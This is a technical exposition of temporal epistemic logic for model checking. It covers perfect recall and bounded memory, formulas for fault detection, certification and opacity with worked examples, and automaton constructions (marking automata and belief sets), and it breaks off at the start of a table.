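Synchronous perfect recall is the usual choice for an adversary or an outside observer. Security analysts normally assume an intruder who recalls every message it has observed, as Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu note in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall* (2020). Bollig and colleagues use synchronous perfect recall for fault diagnosis and for opacity, the requirement that an observer never learns that a secret event has occurred. Since each agent has its own relation, a single formula can refer to both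 a memoryless controller and an eavesdropper with perfect recall.

A small change to the model can make asynchronous perfect recall coincide with synchronous perfect recall. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) adds a bit that all agents can see and that flips at every transition. Consecutive observations then always differ, so reduce removes nothing.

### Perfect recall, no learning, synchrony and a unique initial state

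The relations above are built from observations. Halpern and colleagues instead define four properties of interpreted systems in terms of the agents' local states.

An agent has perfect recall if its local-state sequence is the same at any two points it cannot tell apart. This sequence lists the local states the agent has been in so far, without consecutive repetitions. For example, if its states were l, l, l', l, l, the sequence is l, l', l. Once an agent with perfect recall rules out a run, it never considers that run possible again.

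No learning is the corresponding property for the future. An agent does not learn if, whenever it cannot tell two points apart, it will go through the same sequence of local states from both, again ignoring consecutive repetitions. Richard Ladner and John Reif studied such agents in 1986 in work on blindfold games, where the players observe nothing. But an agent that does not learn may still see things change. In an example from *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, an agent's observation changes from white to grey on both possible paths, but one step later on one of them. Without a clock, the agent sees the same sequence on both.

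A system is synchronous if every agent can distinguish any two points with different step numbers. It has a unique initial state if all runs begin in the same global state, which includes every agent's local state.

Under clock semantics, a system is always synchronous but usually lacks perfect recall. For example, the robot's local state at step 4 is (4, reading 2), which is compatible with a reading of either 0 or 3 at step 3. Both versions of perfect recall in the table satisfy Halpern and colleagues' definition, but only one is synchronous.

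The robot always starts at position 0, but its first reading can be 0 or 1, so its system does not have a unique initial state. Adding a blank first step, at which all agents have the same local state on every run, gives the system a unique initial state and preserves perfect recall. However, the added step can make the system lose the "no learning" property, because an agent with that property would then have to go through the same sequence of local states on every run.

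In a synchronous system with a unique initial state and no learning, no agent can tell any runs apart at the first step, and none ever learns to. At each step, every agent therefore knows φ exactly when φ is true at that step on all runs, so K_a φ and K_b φ are equivalent for any two agents.

### Axioms that link knowledge and time

For formulas with X, U and K_a, Halpern and colleagues determined which axioms each assumption adds to the usual ones for knowledge and time.

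| Assumption | Additional axiom |
|---|---|
| Neither perfect recall nor no learning | none |
| Synchronous perfect recall | K_a X φ → X K_a φ |
| Perfect recall | K_a φ₁ ∧ X(K_a φ₂ ∧ ¬K_a φ₃) → ¬K_a ¬(K_a φ₁ U (K_a φ₂ U ¬φ₃)) |
| Synchronous no learning | X K_a φ → K_a X φ |
| No learning | (K_a φ U K_a ψ) → K_a(K_a φ U K_a ψ) |

Together with the usual axioms, these are complete, meaning that every valid formula can be derived from them. The exceptions all combine the "no learning" property with a unique initial state. If such a system is also synchronous, the axioms must state that all agents know the same things. No complete axiom system exists for the exceptions that lack synchrony and have two or more agents.

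The axiom for synchronous perfect recall follows from the definition of the relation. Suppose that K_a X φ is true at step k of w, and take any w' in L(M) with (w, k + 1) ∼_a (w', k + 1). The first k + 1 observations are the same on both traces, so the first k are too, and (w, k) ∼_a (w', k). Since a knows X φ at step k of w, X φ is true at step k of w'. Therefore φ is true at step k + 1 of w'. This holds for every such w', so K_a φ is true at step k + 1 of w, and X K_a φ is true at step k.

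Under clock semantics the proof fails, because equal observations at step k + 1 do not imply equal observations at step k. The robot provides a counterexample. At step 3 its clock and its reading of 3 put it at position 2. It will be at 2 or 3 one step later, so it knows that it will be in the goal region, and K_r X goal is true. But at step 4 it reads 2 and considers position 1 possible again, so it does not know that it is in the goal region. K_r goal is therefore false at step 4, and X K_r goal is false at step 3.

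*Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators* (Witzel, 2010) describes synchronous perfect recall as a condition on single steps. After any event, each history that the agent considers possible is one that it considered possible before the event, extended by exactly one event. In a logic that quantifies over possible next events, the counterpart of K_a X φ → X K_a φ is valid on exactly the structures that meet this condition.

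The converse axiom, X K_a φ → K_a X φ, holds in synchronous systems without learning. If (w, k) ∼_a (w', k), then (w, k + 1) ∼_a (w', k + 1), because an agent that does not learn cannot start telling the traces apart. So if agent a knows φ at step k + 1 of w, φ is true at step k + 1 of w'. Since this holds for every such w', the agent already knew X φ at step k.

With asynchronous perfect recall, K_a X φ → X K_a φ fails for a different reason, which is that the agent may not be able to tell how many steps have passed. At step 1, the robot in the table is at position 0 or 1, so it knows that it will not be at position 3 at the next step. At step 2, it considers position 3 possible because it cannot tell that only one step has passed.

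The weaker formula K_a G φ → G K_a φ is still valid with asynchronous perfect recall, because whether something is always true does not depend on the number of steps. It follows that knowledge of the past is permanent for these agents too. An early draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* conjectured that this formula was enough for a complete axiom system, but van der Meyden showed in 1994 that it is not. The longer axiom in the table is enough. Under this axiom, if the agent knows φ₁ now and at the next step will know φ₂ but not φ₃, then it now considers possible a future in which it knows φ₁ until it knows φ₂, and then knows φ₂ until φ₃ is false.

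Synchrony alone adds no axiom because formulas with only X, U and K_a cannot express the step number. Past operators make this possible, since ¬Y true holds only at step 1 and Y ¬Y true only at step 2. In a synchronous system, ¬Y true → K_a ¬Y true is valid, as is the corresponding formula for every later step. Past operators also give a simpler axiom for perfect recall, (K_a φ S K_a ψ) → K_a(K_a φ S K_a ψ), which is the axiom for no learning with S in place of U.

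### Errors from the wrong choice

If a designer assumes that an agent remembers more than it does, the designer may conclude that it knows things it does not. On the track where the robot always reaches position 5, F K_r goal is true on every trace under synchronous perfect recall. A designer who relies on this result may build a controller that looks only at the current reading and halts when that reading proves the robot is in the goal region. This controller halts only if it reads 3, and a robot can cross the goal region without getting that reading, as the robot without memory did earlier. A clock does not solve this, because the robot may wait at position 0 until the clock is no longer informative.

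The robot program in the Archive of Formal Proofs halts permanently under synchronous perfect recall, but under clock semantics it can alternate between its two actions forever as the readings change.

Assuming that an eavesdropper has too little memory can hide what it could infer. Suppose a system has a secret bit s, which never changes during a trace. At step 1 the system sends a random bit b. At step 2 it sends 0 if b equals s and 1 otherwise, and from then on it sends only 0s. The eavesdropper sees every bit sent. The requirement G ¬W_a s means the eavesdropper never knows whether s is 1 or 0.

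Under observational and clock semantics, the system meets this requirement, because each message is compatible with both values of s. An eavesdropper with synchronous perfect recall compares the first two messages and learns s at step 2 on every trace. With asynchronous perfect recall, the eavesdropper learns s only if b is 0 and s is 1, because only that trace produces a 0 followed by a 1. If b is 1, the eavesdropper sees a 1 followed by a 0 for either value of s, because it cannot tell whether the system sent one 1 or two.

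Which error is possible depends on the formula. With more memory, K_a ranges over fewer points. More memory can therefore make a formula true but never false if every knowledge operator in it is under an even number of negations, and false but never true if every one is under an odd number. (An implication φ → ψ counts as ¬φ ∨ ψ.) When the agent's actual memory is uncertain, it is safe to underestimate it for a requirement like F K_r goal and to overestimate it for one like G ¬W_a s. Neither is safe for a formula that combines both kinds of operator, such as one that requires an agent to learn one fact and never learn another.

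Belardinelli and colleagues studied memory windows in a branching-time logic, which can express that some future has a given property. They proved that if a formula uses only knowledge and the existence of futures, without negation, and holds with a given window, it also holds with every longer window and with perfect recall. They assume that a basic fact true of a shorter history stays true when the history is extended.

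In these systems, agents also act on what they remember, so memory can affect which behaviours are possible. In one example, two trains share a tunnel, and a train that has waited three time steps withdraws its request to enter. The formula to check requires that some train can wait three time steps and later be in the tunnel. It contains no knowledge operator, but the result still depends on the window. With a window of 5, for instance, a train can recall how long it has been waiting.

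### Building bounded memory into the model

An agent with finite memory is equivalent to a memoryless agent in a larger model. Suppose agent a's memory has a finite set of states Q_a and an update function δ_a that maps each memory state and observation to the next memory state. Each state of the larger model M' is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original model M and q is in Q_a. For each transition of M from s to s' with letter σ, and each q in Q_a, M' has a transition from (s, q) to (s', δ_a(q, obs_a(σ))). This transition's letter is σ together with new propositions that encode q and that only a can see. The pair (s, q) is accepting if s is accepting.

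The memory has only one possible update at each step, so every trace of M corresponds to exactly one trace of M'. In M', agent a makes the same observation at two points exactly when its observation in M and its memory state are the same at both. Observational semantics in M' therefore gives agent a the same knowledge as the finite-state memory does in M.

With a window of 2, the robot's memory holds the previous reading, or a blank at step 1. The original automaton has 7 states and 32 transitions. The larger one has 85 transitions and 17 reachable states, made up of one initial state and one state for each possible pair of position and reading. At step 4 the robot's reading is 2 and its previous reading was 3, which leaves positions 2 and 3 as the only possibilities.

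With several agents, the sizes of their memories multiply. Ten agents with seven memory states each can make the model 7^10, or about 282 million, times larger. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* shows that, in general, the reduction is polynomial in the size of the formula, the model and the memories, but exponential in the number of agents.

The number of memory states also grows exponentially with the window size n, because the agent has to store the previous n − 1 observations in addition to the current one. The robot, with its six readings and a window of 10, could need up to 6^9, or about 10 million, memory states. If n is written in binary, the growth is doubly exponential in the length of the input, since the number 1,000 takes only ten binary digits.

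A memory designed for the task can be smaller and work better. Suppose the robot reads 0, 2 and 3, and then stays at position 2 and keeps reading 2. With perfect recall, it always knows that it is in the goal region, because the 3 ruled out position 1 for good. With a window, it loses this knowledge once the window contains only 2s, because a robot at position 1 could have had the same readings. No fixed window is long enough to prevent this. The robot could instead store only the set of positions compatible with its readings so far, and update this set at each step. Only 14 such sets can occur on this track, so the robot needs just four bits of memory to know as much about its current position as it would from the full log.

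An agent's complete log keeps growing, so in general no finite memory can hold it. But checking a formula under perfect recall often does not require the log. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018) shows this even for a logic with operators that change what an agent can observe. It is enough to track the current state, the agent's current way of observing, and the set of states the agent considers possible.

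## Writing a requirement as a formula

Once the model, the observations and the agent's memory are settled, the requirement still has to be written as a formula. It usually starts as an English sentence, such as "the monitor detects every error" or "nobody can find out that the file was opened", which leaves much unspecified. In this section, every observer has synchronous perfect recall.

### Detecting a hidden fault

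Let e be true at a step where an error occurs, and suppose agent a cannot see e. "Every error" becomes G(e → …). "Detects" becomes K_a P e, with P because detection may come late. The English sentence sets no deadline, and the formula depends on which one the designer has in mind:

- G(e → K_a e): a knows about the error at the step where it occurs.
- G(e → F≤D K_a P e): a knows within D steps that an error has occurred.
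- G(e → F K_a P e): a knows at some point that an error has occurred.

Here F≤D φ stands for φ ∨ X φ ∨ … ∨ X^D φ, and X^D for D copies of X. Because knowledge of the past is permanent, a knows P e at some point within D steps exactly when it knows P e after D steps. The second formula is therefore equivalent to G(e → X^D K_a P e).

The last two formulas are too weak for errors that recur. Once a knows about the first error, K_a P e stays true, so later errors count as detected without any new evidence. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) presents requirement patterns for the on-board components that detect faults in satellites and space rovers. The bounded pattern uses K_a P≤D e, meaning a knows an error has occurred within the last D steps. The exact pattern, G(e → X^D K_a Y^D e), requires that D steps after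 each error, a knows that an error occurred exactly D steps ago.

### Four small systems

Bollig tries such formulas on four small languages over the propositions p, r and e, where agent a sees p and r but not e. In the notation below, {p}* means any finite number of steps (possibly zero) with the letter {p}, {p}^ω means {p} forever, and + means "or".

- S1: {p}^ω + {p}* {p,e} {p} {r}^ω
- S2: {p}^ω + {p}* {p,e} {p}^ω
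- S3: {p}^ω + {p}* {e} {p}^ω
- S4: {p}^ω + {p}* {p,e} {p}* {r}^ω

All four contain the fault-free trace {p}^ω, so as long as agent a has seen only p, it cannot rule out this trace.

| Requirement | Formula | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at once | G(e → K_a e) | false | false | true | false |
| Detection within 1 step | G(e → F≤1 K_a P e) | false | false | true | false |
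| Detection within 2 steps | G(e → F≤2 K_a P e) | true | false | true | false |
| Eventual detection | G(e → F K_a P e) | true | false | true | true |

In S1, an error at step k is followed by one more p and then by r from step k + 2 on. Up to step k + 1, a has seen only p. At step k + 2 it sees r, which never appears on the fault-free trace, so it knows that an error has occurred. It also knows when the error occurred, because r always starts two steps after the error.

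In S2, the observations on a faulty trace are the same as on the fault-free one, so a never learns of any error.

In S3, p is missing at the step where the error occurs. Agent a sees an empty observation where the fault-free trace would have shown p, so it knows about the error immediately. From the next step on it sees p again, and K_a P e stays true only because a remembers the gap. G(e → K_a e) is true on S3. Bollig's notes list it as false on all four languages, on the grounds that a observes {p,e} as {p}, but the error letter in S3 is {e}. Elsewhere the same notes correctly give S3 a detection delay of 0.

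### Eventual detection without a deadline

In S4, r appears on every faulty trace and on no other, so a eventually learns of every error. But the delay has no upper bound. For any number D, S4 contains a trace with an error at step 1, then D steps of {p}, then r forever. At step D + 1, a has seen p at every step, as on the fault-free trace, so it does not yet know about the error. When r appears, a may still not know when the error occurred. If r first appears at step 5, the error could have occurred at any step from 1 to 4.

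This gap between eventual and bounded detection comes from the accepting states. An automaton for S4 has a state where it waits after the error, reading {p}. That state must not be accepting. Otherwise a run could stay there forever, so the model would also contain the faulty traces of S2 and eventual detection would fail.

Bollig notes that the gap disappears when every state is accepting. If such a model has n states and, on some trace, a still does not know about an error n² steps after it occurred, then some other trace has the same observations up to that point and no error. From the error on, a run of the first trace and a run of the second pass through n² + 1 pairs of states. Only n² different pairs exist, so some pair occurs twice. Repeating the stretch between the two occurrences forever gives a faulty trace and a fault-free trace with the same observations at every step. Both belong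 to the model because every state is accepting, so a never learns of the error on the faulty one. If detection is eventual in such a model, it therefore takes at most n² steps.

Accepting conditions often represent fairness assumptions, for example that a message sent again and again eventually arrives. *Fault Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems under Non-Deterministic Observations with Output Fairness* (2022) describes how, under a fairness assumption, an unreliable sensor eventually gives the informative output but can take arbitrarily long to do so. *Diagnosability of fair transition systems* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that prove diagnosability under fairness and find sufficient delays. If someone has to shut a machine down before an error damages it, the requirement needs an explicit bound D on the detection delay, because eventual detection could come too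 late.

### Diagnosers and the formula for bounded detection

Engineers usually define diagnosis without any logic, in terms of an alarm. A D-delay diagnoser is a function diag that maps each sequence of a's observations to 0 or 1 and meets two conditions:

1. No false alarms: as long as no error has occurred, diag gives 0.
2. Detection: if an error occurs at step k, diag gives 1 at every step from k + D on.

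Bollig and colleagues prove that a model M has a D-delay diagnoser if and only if M ⊨ G(e → F≤D K_a P e).

Suppose first that the formula holds. Let diag(u) be 1 if M, u ⊨_a P e, meaning that a knows P e, and 0 otherwise. If no error has occurred so far, P e is false on the actual trace, so a does not know P e and diag gives 0. If an error occurs at step k, K_a P e becomes true by step k + D and stays true, so diag gives 1 from then on.

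Conversely, suppose that a D-delay diagnoser exists and that an error occurs at step k of a trace w. By the detection condition, diag gives 1 at step k + D. Take any trace w' that a cannot tell apart from w at that step. The observations are the same, so diag also gives 1 on w'. Since diag gives no false alarms, an error must have occurred on w' by step k + D, so P e is true there. This holds for every such w', so K_a P e is true at step k + D of w, and the formula holds.

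The second half of the proof makes no assumption about how diag works, so diag could be a table, a handwritten rule or a trained classifier. If the formula is false, no monitor with these observations can meet both conditions, so the designer has to add a sensor, allow a longer delay or accept some false or missed alarms.

The proof also shows that an alarm without false positives can be on only when K_a P e is true. Bozzano and colleagues call a diagnoser maximal if its alarm A is on whenever K_a P e is true, written G(K_a P e → A). If a maximal diagnoser has no false positives, its alarm is therefore on exactly when a knows that an error has occurred.

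Many real systems do not satisfy the formula, because some faults stay hidden on some traces. Bozzano and colleagues give the example of a burnt-out light bulb, which nobody can detect until someone tries to switch it on. For such systems they weaken the requirement to G((e ∧ F K_a P e) → F A), so that the alarm must go off only for errors that a can come to know about. Thales Alenia Space used requirements of this kind in a case study based on the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter. The model had 11 components and 10 faults, and the tool generated a diagnoser with 754 states. If a can never come to know about any error, an alarm that never goes off satisfies the weaker formula.

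### Certifying that no fault has occurred

Sometimes the observer has to establish the opposite, for instance that a batch of measurements is usable because the instrument was working. It generally cannot certify the present moment, since a recent error may not have shown yet. The requirement therefore allows a lag of D steps:

X^D G(H ¬e → K_a Y^D H ¬e)

From step D + 1 on, whenever there has been no error so far, a knows there was none up to D steps ago. S1 satisfies this with D = 2. After six readings of p, a knows the first four steps were free of errors, because an error at step 4 or earlier would have produced r by step 6. In S4, an error at step 1 can stay hidden for any length of time, so a can never know that even the first step was free of errors.

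For a single observer, a system satisfies this requirement with delay D exactly when it satisfies bounded detection with the same D. Both fail because of a pair of traces that look the same to a:

- Detection fails if one trace has an error at some step k, the other has none up to step k + D, and the observations agree up to step k + D.
- Certification fails if one trace has no error up to some step n, the other has an error at a step k ≤ n − D, and the observations agree up to step n.

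A pair of the first kind is also of the second kind, with n = k + D. A pair of the second kind becomes one of the first kind if we look only at steps up to k + D, since observations that agree up to n also agree up to any earlier step.

One can also write such conditions on pairs of traces directly in HyperLTL, a temporal logic whose formulas quantify over traces explicitly. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022) does this for diagnosability, opacity and related properties.

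### Several observers

In a large plant or network, no single monitor may see enough to detect every fault. The requirement that at least one of them does so is a disjunction, here for two observers:

G(e → F≤D (K_a₁ P e ∨ K_a₂ P e))

The disjunction is inside G, so one observer can detect some errors and the other can detect the rest. Moving it outside, as in G(e → F≤D K_a₁ P e) ∨ G(e → F≤D K_a₂ P e), would require a single observer to detect every error on a trace.

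With two observers, detecting errors and certifying their absence are no longer equivalent. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, a device runs a test when it starts. If the test succeeds, the device sends a report on one of two channels, and if it fails, it sends nothing. Observer a₁ receives only channel 1 and a₂ only channel 2:

({p₁} + {p₂} + {e}) ∅^ω

After a success, the observer that receives the report knows that there has been no error and keeps this knowledge, so one of the two can always certify the absence of an error with delay 0. Neither can ever detect an error, because a₁ receives nothing after a failure but would also receive nothing if a success had been reported on channel 2, and the same is true of a₂ and channel 1.

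The reverse also happens in Bollig's language ∅* {e} ({p₁} + {p₂}) ∅^ω, where a report on one of the channels follows one step after the error. The observer who receives it knows about the error, so detection takes one step. But until then neither observer can certify anything, because each must allow that an earlier error was reported to the other.

The argument for one observer relied on the symmetry of "looks the same", meaning that if trace w looks like w', then w' looks like w. With two observers, detection fails when a single faulty trace has a fault-free lookalike for each observer, and the two lookalikes can be different traces. In the startup example, the failed test looks to a₁ like a success reported on channel 2, and to a₂ like a success reported on channel 1. Neither success has a faulty lookalike for the observer that received the report, so certification still works.

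Someone who saw both channels would notice the failure immediately. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Discrete Event Systems using Unconditional and Conditional Decisions* (Wang, Yoo and Lafortune) studies intermediate arrangements in which local diagnosers can make conditional decisions. In the startup example, each observer could report a failure on the condition that the other does not report a success.

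### Keeping a secret

For a secret event s that a cannot see, the formula G ¬K_a P s expresses opacity. Bollig and colleagues show that it matches the usual definition in terms of traces, which requires that whenever s has occurred, there is a trace with the same observations on which it has not. Where s has not occurred, ¬K_a P s is automatically true, because a cannot know something false.

If e is the secret, only S2 of the four languages above is opaque. Diagnosis requires every error to be revealed and opacity requires every error to be hidden, so a system can fail both. A system that contains all the traces of S1 and S2 does, because it reveals some errors and hides others.

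Opacity in this form is one-sided, since it allows a to learn that the event has *not* occurred. Bollig considers this appropriate for something like access to a confidential file, where an observer may see general activity but should never be sure that anyone opened the file. For attributes such as health status or membership of a protected group, both answers are sensitive. The two-sided requirement is

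G ¬(K_a P s ∨ K_a ¬P s)

or G ¬W_a P s for short. It can fail for a harmless reason. Suppose a sees only p. The language {p}^ω + {p,s} {p}^ω satisfies the two-sided requirement, but {p}^ω + {p} {p,s} {p}^ω does not, because at step 1 of the second language a knows that the event has not occurred yet. It has learned nothing about whether the event will occur at step 2. If that is all the designer wants to hide, the requirement should start one step later, X G ¬W_a P s.

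### Common mistakes

Writing K_a e instead of K_a P e makes a detection requirement too strong. G(e → F K_a e) is false on S1, even though agent a learns of every error there within two steps, because e is no longer true by the time r appears. A sign of this mistake is a counterexample trace in which the evidence arrives as it should. Leaving out P is worse in a secrecy requirement because the check succeeds. S1 satisfies G ¬K_a e even though agent a learns of every error.

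Another mistake is to write K_a F φ for F K_a φ. Suppose S2 loses its fault-free trace, leaving {p}* {p,e} {p}^ω. An error is then certain, so K_a F e is true at step 1. But a can never tell whether the error has happened, so F K_a P e is false on every trace. When K_a F e is the whole requirement, the result does not depend on what a sees, since M ⊨ K_a F e is equivalent to M ⊨ F e. A simple test is to repeat the check with AP_a empty. If the requirement still holds, either a can detect the event by counting steps or the formula does not express detection. K_a F is the right order for prediction. One of Bollig's candidate formulas for predictability, G(F≤D e → K_a F≤D e), requires that whenever an error will occur within D steps, a knows it will.

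A formula can also require knowledge of *when* something happened although the requirement was only to know *that* it happened. Bollig sets an exercise on the almost correct formula G(e → X^D K_a Y^D P e), which requires a to know, D steps after an error at step k, that an error had occurred by step k. Suppose the error always occurs at step 1 or step 2 and a sees only p. From step 2 on, a knows that an error has occurred, so detection takes at most one step. But a never learns whether it occurred at step 1, so the formula is false for every D. The corresponding mistake for certification is to omit Y^D, which gives G(H ¬e → X^D K_a H ¬e). For any D of at least 1, this formula is false even on S3, where a sees every error immediately, because an error can occur during the D steps.

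One-sided secrecy can pass a check while exposing most of the people it was meant to protect. Suppose s means that a patient tested positive, and that the clinic issues a certificate p to some of the patients who tested negative:

{s} ∅^ω + ∅^ω + ∅ {p} ∅^ω

An observer who sees only certificates never knows that a patient tested positive, because some negative patients have no certificate either, so G ¬K_a P s is true. But every certificate reveals a negative result. This kind of leak shows up when G ¬K_a P s holds but G ¬W_a P s fails, with a counterexample in which the secret event never occurs. If the clinic issued certificates to all negative patients, the absence of a certificate would reveal a positive result, and G ¬K_a P s would fail too.

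A mistake in the model is harder to find than one in the formula. S3 satisfies every detection requirement in the table, but only because p never goes missing on a healthy trace. If the real sensor sometimes drops a reading, the model should also contain {p}* ∅ {p}^ω. A missing p then no longer proves a fault, and even eventual detection fails. Leaving out transmission delays is a similar mistake. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) points out that a delay enlarges the set of states the system may be in. In S1, if r can take up to three steps to reach the observer, detection can take five steps instead of two.

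In the extreme case, the model leaves out the event itself, so G(e → …) is true whatever follows the arrow. Bozzano and colleagues describe a device with two sensors, where the observer can see whether their outputs differ but not the outputs themselves. If the model allows at most one fault, the observer can never tell which sensor has failed. If it allows two, the observer can detect that both have failed, because the device stops working. In the single-fault model, a requirement to detect a double failure is true only because no double failure occurs, and the corresponding alarm never goes off. Bozzano and colleagues therefore check that each alarm is on at some point in some trace and off at some point in some trace. For a formula without an alarm, the equivalent check is that M ⊨ G ¬e is false.

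Fairness assumptions also remove traces, and specialists can get them wrong. *Diagnosability under Weak Fairness* reports a major flaw in an earlier published approach to diagnosis under such an assumption and gives a corrected definition.

A designer who is unsure whether some behaviour can occur can safely include it in the model when checking the detection formulas above. More traces can only reduce what a knows about e, so if every error is detectable in the larger model, it is also detectable in the smaller one. Extra behaviour is dangerous for secrecy, because a secrecy formula can then be true in the model but false in the real system. Suppose the real system is S1, and the designer adds the fault-free traces {p}* {r}^ω because r might appear without an error. In the enlarged model, a can no longer infer an error from r, and G ¬K_a P e is true, even though r still reveals every error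 in the real system.

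## Checking a formula against a model and monitoring a running system

A model usually has infinitely many traces, each with infinitely many steps, so a model checker cannot evaluate the satisfaction clauses point by point. Bollig instead translates the formula into an automaton, from the innermost subformulas outwards. Checking the formula on all traces then becomes a search in a finite graph. The part of the automaton that handles K_a can also run alongside the real system as a monitor. Agents have synchronous perfect recall unless stated otherwise.

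### Automata that mark where a formula is true

A marking automaton for φ is a Büchi automaton A_φ that accepts exactly the traces of the model M and in which each state is marked 0 or 1. On every accepting run, the state after k letters is marked 1 if and only if φ is true at step k of the trace. The initial state's mark is meaningless because that state comes before the first letter. Bollig calls such an automaton a transducer and constructs it for the strict temporal operators. The construction for the ordinary operators follows.

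**Propositions.** A_p has two copies of each state q of M, written (q, 0) and (q, 1). For each transition of M from q to q' with letter σ, both copies of q have a transition with letter σ to (q', 1) if p is in σ, and to (q', 0) otherwise. The bit in each copy is its mark, and it is needed because transitions with and without p can lead to the same state of M.

**Negation.** A_¬ψ is A_ψ with the marks swapped.

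**Conjunction.** The automata for ψ₁ and ψ₂ run in parallel on the same letters, and a pair of states has mark 1 if both of its members do. Both runs must be accepting, but they may visit their accepting states at different times. The combined automaton therefore has a flag showing which of the two must visit an accepting state next. The flag switches at each such visit, and the combined run is accepting if the flag switches infinitely often.

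**Since.** ψ₁ S ψ₂ is true at step k if and only if

- ψ₂ is true at step k, or
- ψ₁ is true at step k, and ψ₁ S ψ₂ is true at step k − 1.

The automaton runs A_ψ₁ and A_ψ₂ side by side and adds a bit θ, which starts at 0. After each letter, the rule sets θ from the two new marks and the old value of θ. For P e, short for true S e, the bit becomes 1 at the first error and stays 1. For Y ψ, the bit stores the previous mark of A_ψ and is 0 at step 1.

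**Until.** The rule for ψ₁ U ψ₂ refers to the next step instead of the previous one. The formula is true at step k if and only if

- ψ₂ is true at step k, or
- ψ₁ is true at step k, and ψ₁ U ψ₂ is true at step k + 1.

After k letters, the automaton has not yet read the next one, so it has to guess the value of θ. It has transitions to both values, and a run can continue only if each pair of consecutive values obeys the rule. This excludes every wrong guess except setting θ to 1 at every step when ψ₁ is true forever and ψ₂ never is. An extra acceptance condition excludes runs with this guess by requiring that, at infinitely many steps, θ is 0 or ψ₂ is true.

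The guesses on an accepting run are then always correct. Suppose first that ψ₁ U ψ₂ is true at step k, so ψ₂ is true at some step j ≥ k and ψ₁ is true at every step from k to j − 1. By the rule, θ is 1 at step j, then at step j − 1, and so on back to step k. Conversely, suppose that θ is 1 at step k. As long as ψ₂ is false, the rule requires ψ₁ to be true and θ to be 1 again at the next step. If ψ₂ never became true, θ would stay 1 forever and the run would not be accepting. So ψ₂ becomes true at some step, and ψ₁ is true until then.

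For X ψ, the guessed bit has to equal the next mark of A_ψ, and no extra acceptance condition is necessary.

### Belief sets

The truth of K_a ψ at a step depends on all traces with the same observations so far. An automaton can follow all of them at once by storing the set of states they may have reached. First, delete from A_ψ every state from which no accepting run continues. The belief-set automaton for a and ψ then works as follows:

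- Its states are sets of states of A_ψ, called belief sets.
- It starts in {ι}, where ι is the initial state of A_ψ.
- From a belief set B, the observation o leads to the set δ(B, o). This set contains every q' for which A_ψ has a transition from some q in B to q' with a letter σ such that obs_a(σ) = o.
- A belief set is positive if all its states have mark 1.

This is the subset construction, the standard way of making a nondeterministic automaton deterministic. According to *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, John Reif was the first to use it to eliminate imperfect information, in two-player games.

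A puzzle in *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) shows how belief sets shrink. One of five numbered coins is false and either lighter or heavier than the others, and a sixth coin is known to be good. The agent must find the false coin in two weighings. Its belief set starts with ten possibilities. The first weighing compares coins 1 and 2 with coins 5 and 6. If the left side is lighter, three possibilities remain: 1 is light, 2 is light or 5 is heavy. Weighing 1 against 2 then identifies the false coin. If the first weighing balances, the false coin is 3 or 4, and weighing 3 against 6 decides between them. If that also balances, the belief set still has two members, since coin 4 may be light or heavy, but the agent knows that coin 4 is false because it is false in both.

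The belief-set automaton is correct because of an invariant. After the observations u, a state q is in the belief set B_u if and only if A_ψ has a finite run that ends in q and whose letters give u.

The proof is by induction on the length of u. If u is empty, the only such run is the one with no transitions, which ends in ι, and the belief set is {ι}. Now suppose the claim holds for u, and let o be the next observation.

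- Let q' be in the new belief set δ(B_u, o). Then some q in B_u has a transition to q' with a letter σ that a observes as o. By assumption, a run with observations u ends in q. Adding the transition gives a run with observations uo that ends in q'.
- Conversely, let a run with observations uo end in q'. Without its last transition, it is a run with observations u, so by assumption it ends in a state of B_u. The last transition leads from that state to q' with observation o, so q' is in δ(B_u, o).

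So for any sequence u of k observations that a can make in M, B_u is positive if and only if M, u ⊨_a ψ. First suppose that B_u is positive, and take any trace w in L(M) with these observations. After k letters, an accepting run of A_ψ over w is in a state of B_u. This state has mark 1, so ψ is true at step k of w. Conversely, suppose that M, u ⊨_a ψ, and take any q in B_u. Some run with observations u ends in q, and because of the deletion it continues to an accepting run over a trace w in L(M). Since ψ is true at step k of w, the mark of q is 1.

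Without the deletion, the result could be wrong. Suppose we remove the fault-free trace from S4, leaving {p}* {p,e} {p}* {r}^ω. Every trace then contains r, so a knows F r from step 1. But the automaton for F r also has runs on which the guess is always that r will never appear. These runs satisfy the rule at every step, and only the acceptance condition excludes them. If their states stayed in the belief sets, K_a F r would be evaluated as false.

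Bollig and colleagues leave such states in the set and test them when they need the truth value. In their version, K_a ψ is false if and only if some member of the belief set has mark 0 and an accepting continuation. The algorithm can run this test without first building and trimming the whole automaton.

The marking automaton for K_a ψ runs the belief-set automaton in parallel with M. Its states are pairs (B, q) of a belief set and a state of M. When it reads a letter σ, it moves q along a transition of M and updates B to δ(B, obs_a(σ)). A pair has mark 1 if B is positive, and it is accepting if q is accepting. The marks are correct because M, u ⊨_a ψ is equivalent to M, w, k ⊨ K_a ψ.

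For asynchronous perfect recall, *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* changes only the update. The set stays the same until the observation changes. The new set then contains all successors that fit the new observation, plus every state the system can reach from them without another change in observation. These extra states are why the robot on the track considered position 5 possible at step 5 under this semantics.

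### The final search

M satisfies φ if and only if A_φ has no accepting run whose state after the first letter has mark 0. An accepting run can continue from a state exactly when that state can reach a cycle containing an accepting state. The algorithm looks for a path that starts with a transition to a state with mark 0 and ends in such a cycle. If it finds one, the path and cycle give a counterexample trace, which has a finite beginning followed by a part that repeats forever. If it finds none, φ is true at step 1 of every trace. An implementation can generate the states of A_φ as the search reaches them, so it need not build all the belief sets.

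### Checking eventual detection on S4

In S4, the observation r eventually follows every error, but the delay is arbitrary. The requirement is G(e → F K_a P e), where a sees p and r but not e. An automaton for S4 has three states: q0 (no error yet), q1 (an error has occurred, but a still sees p) and q2 (a sees r). States q0 and q2 are accepting.

| From | Letter | To | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
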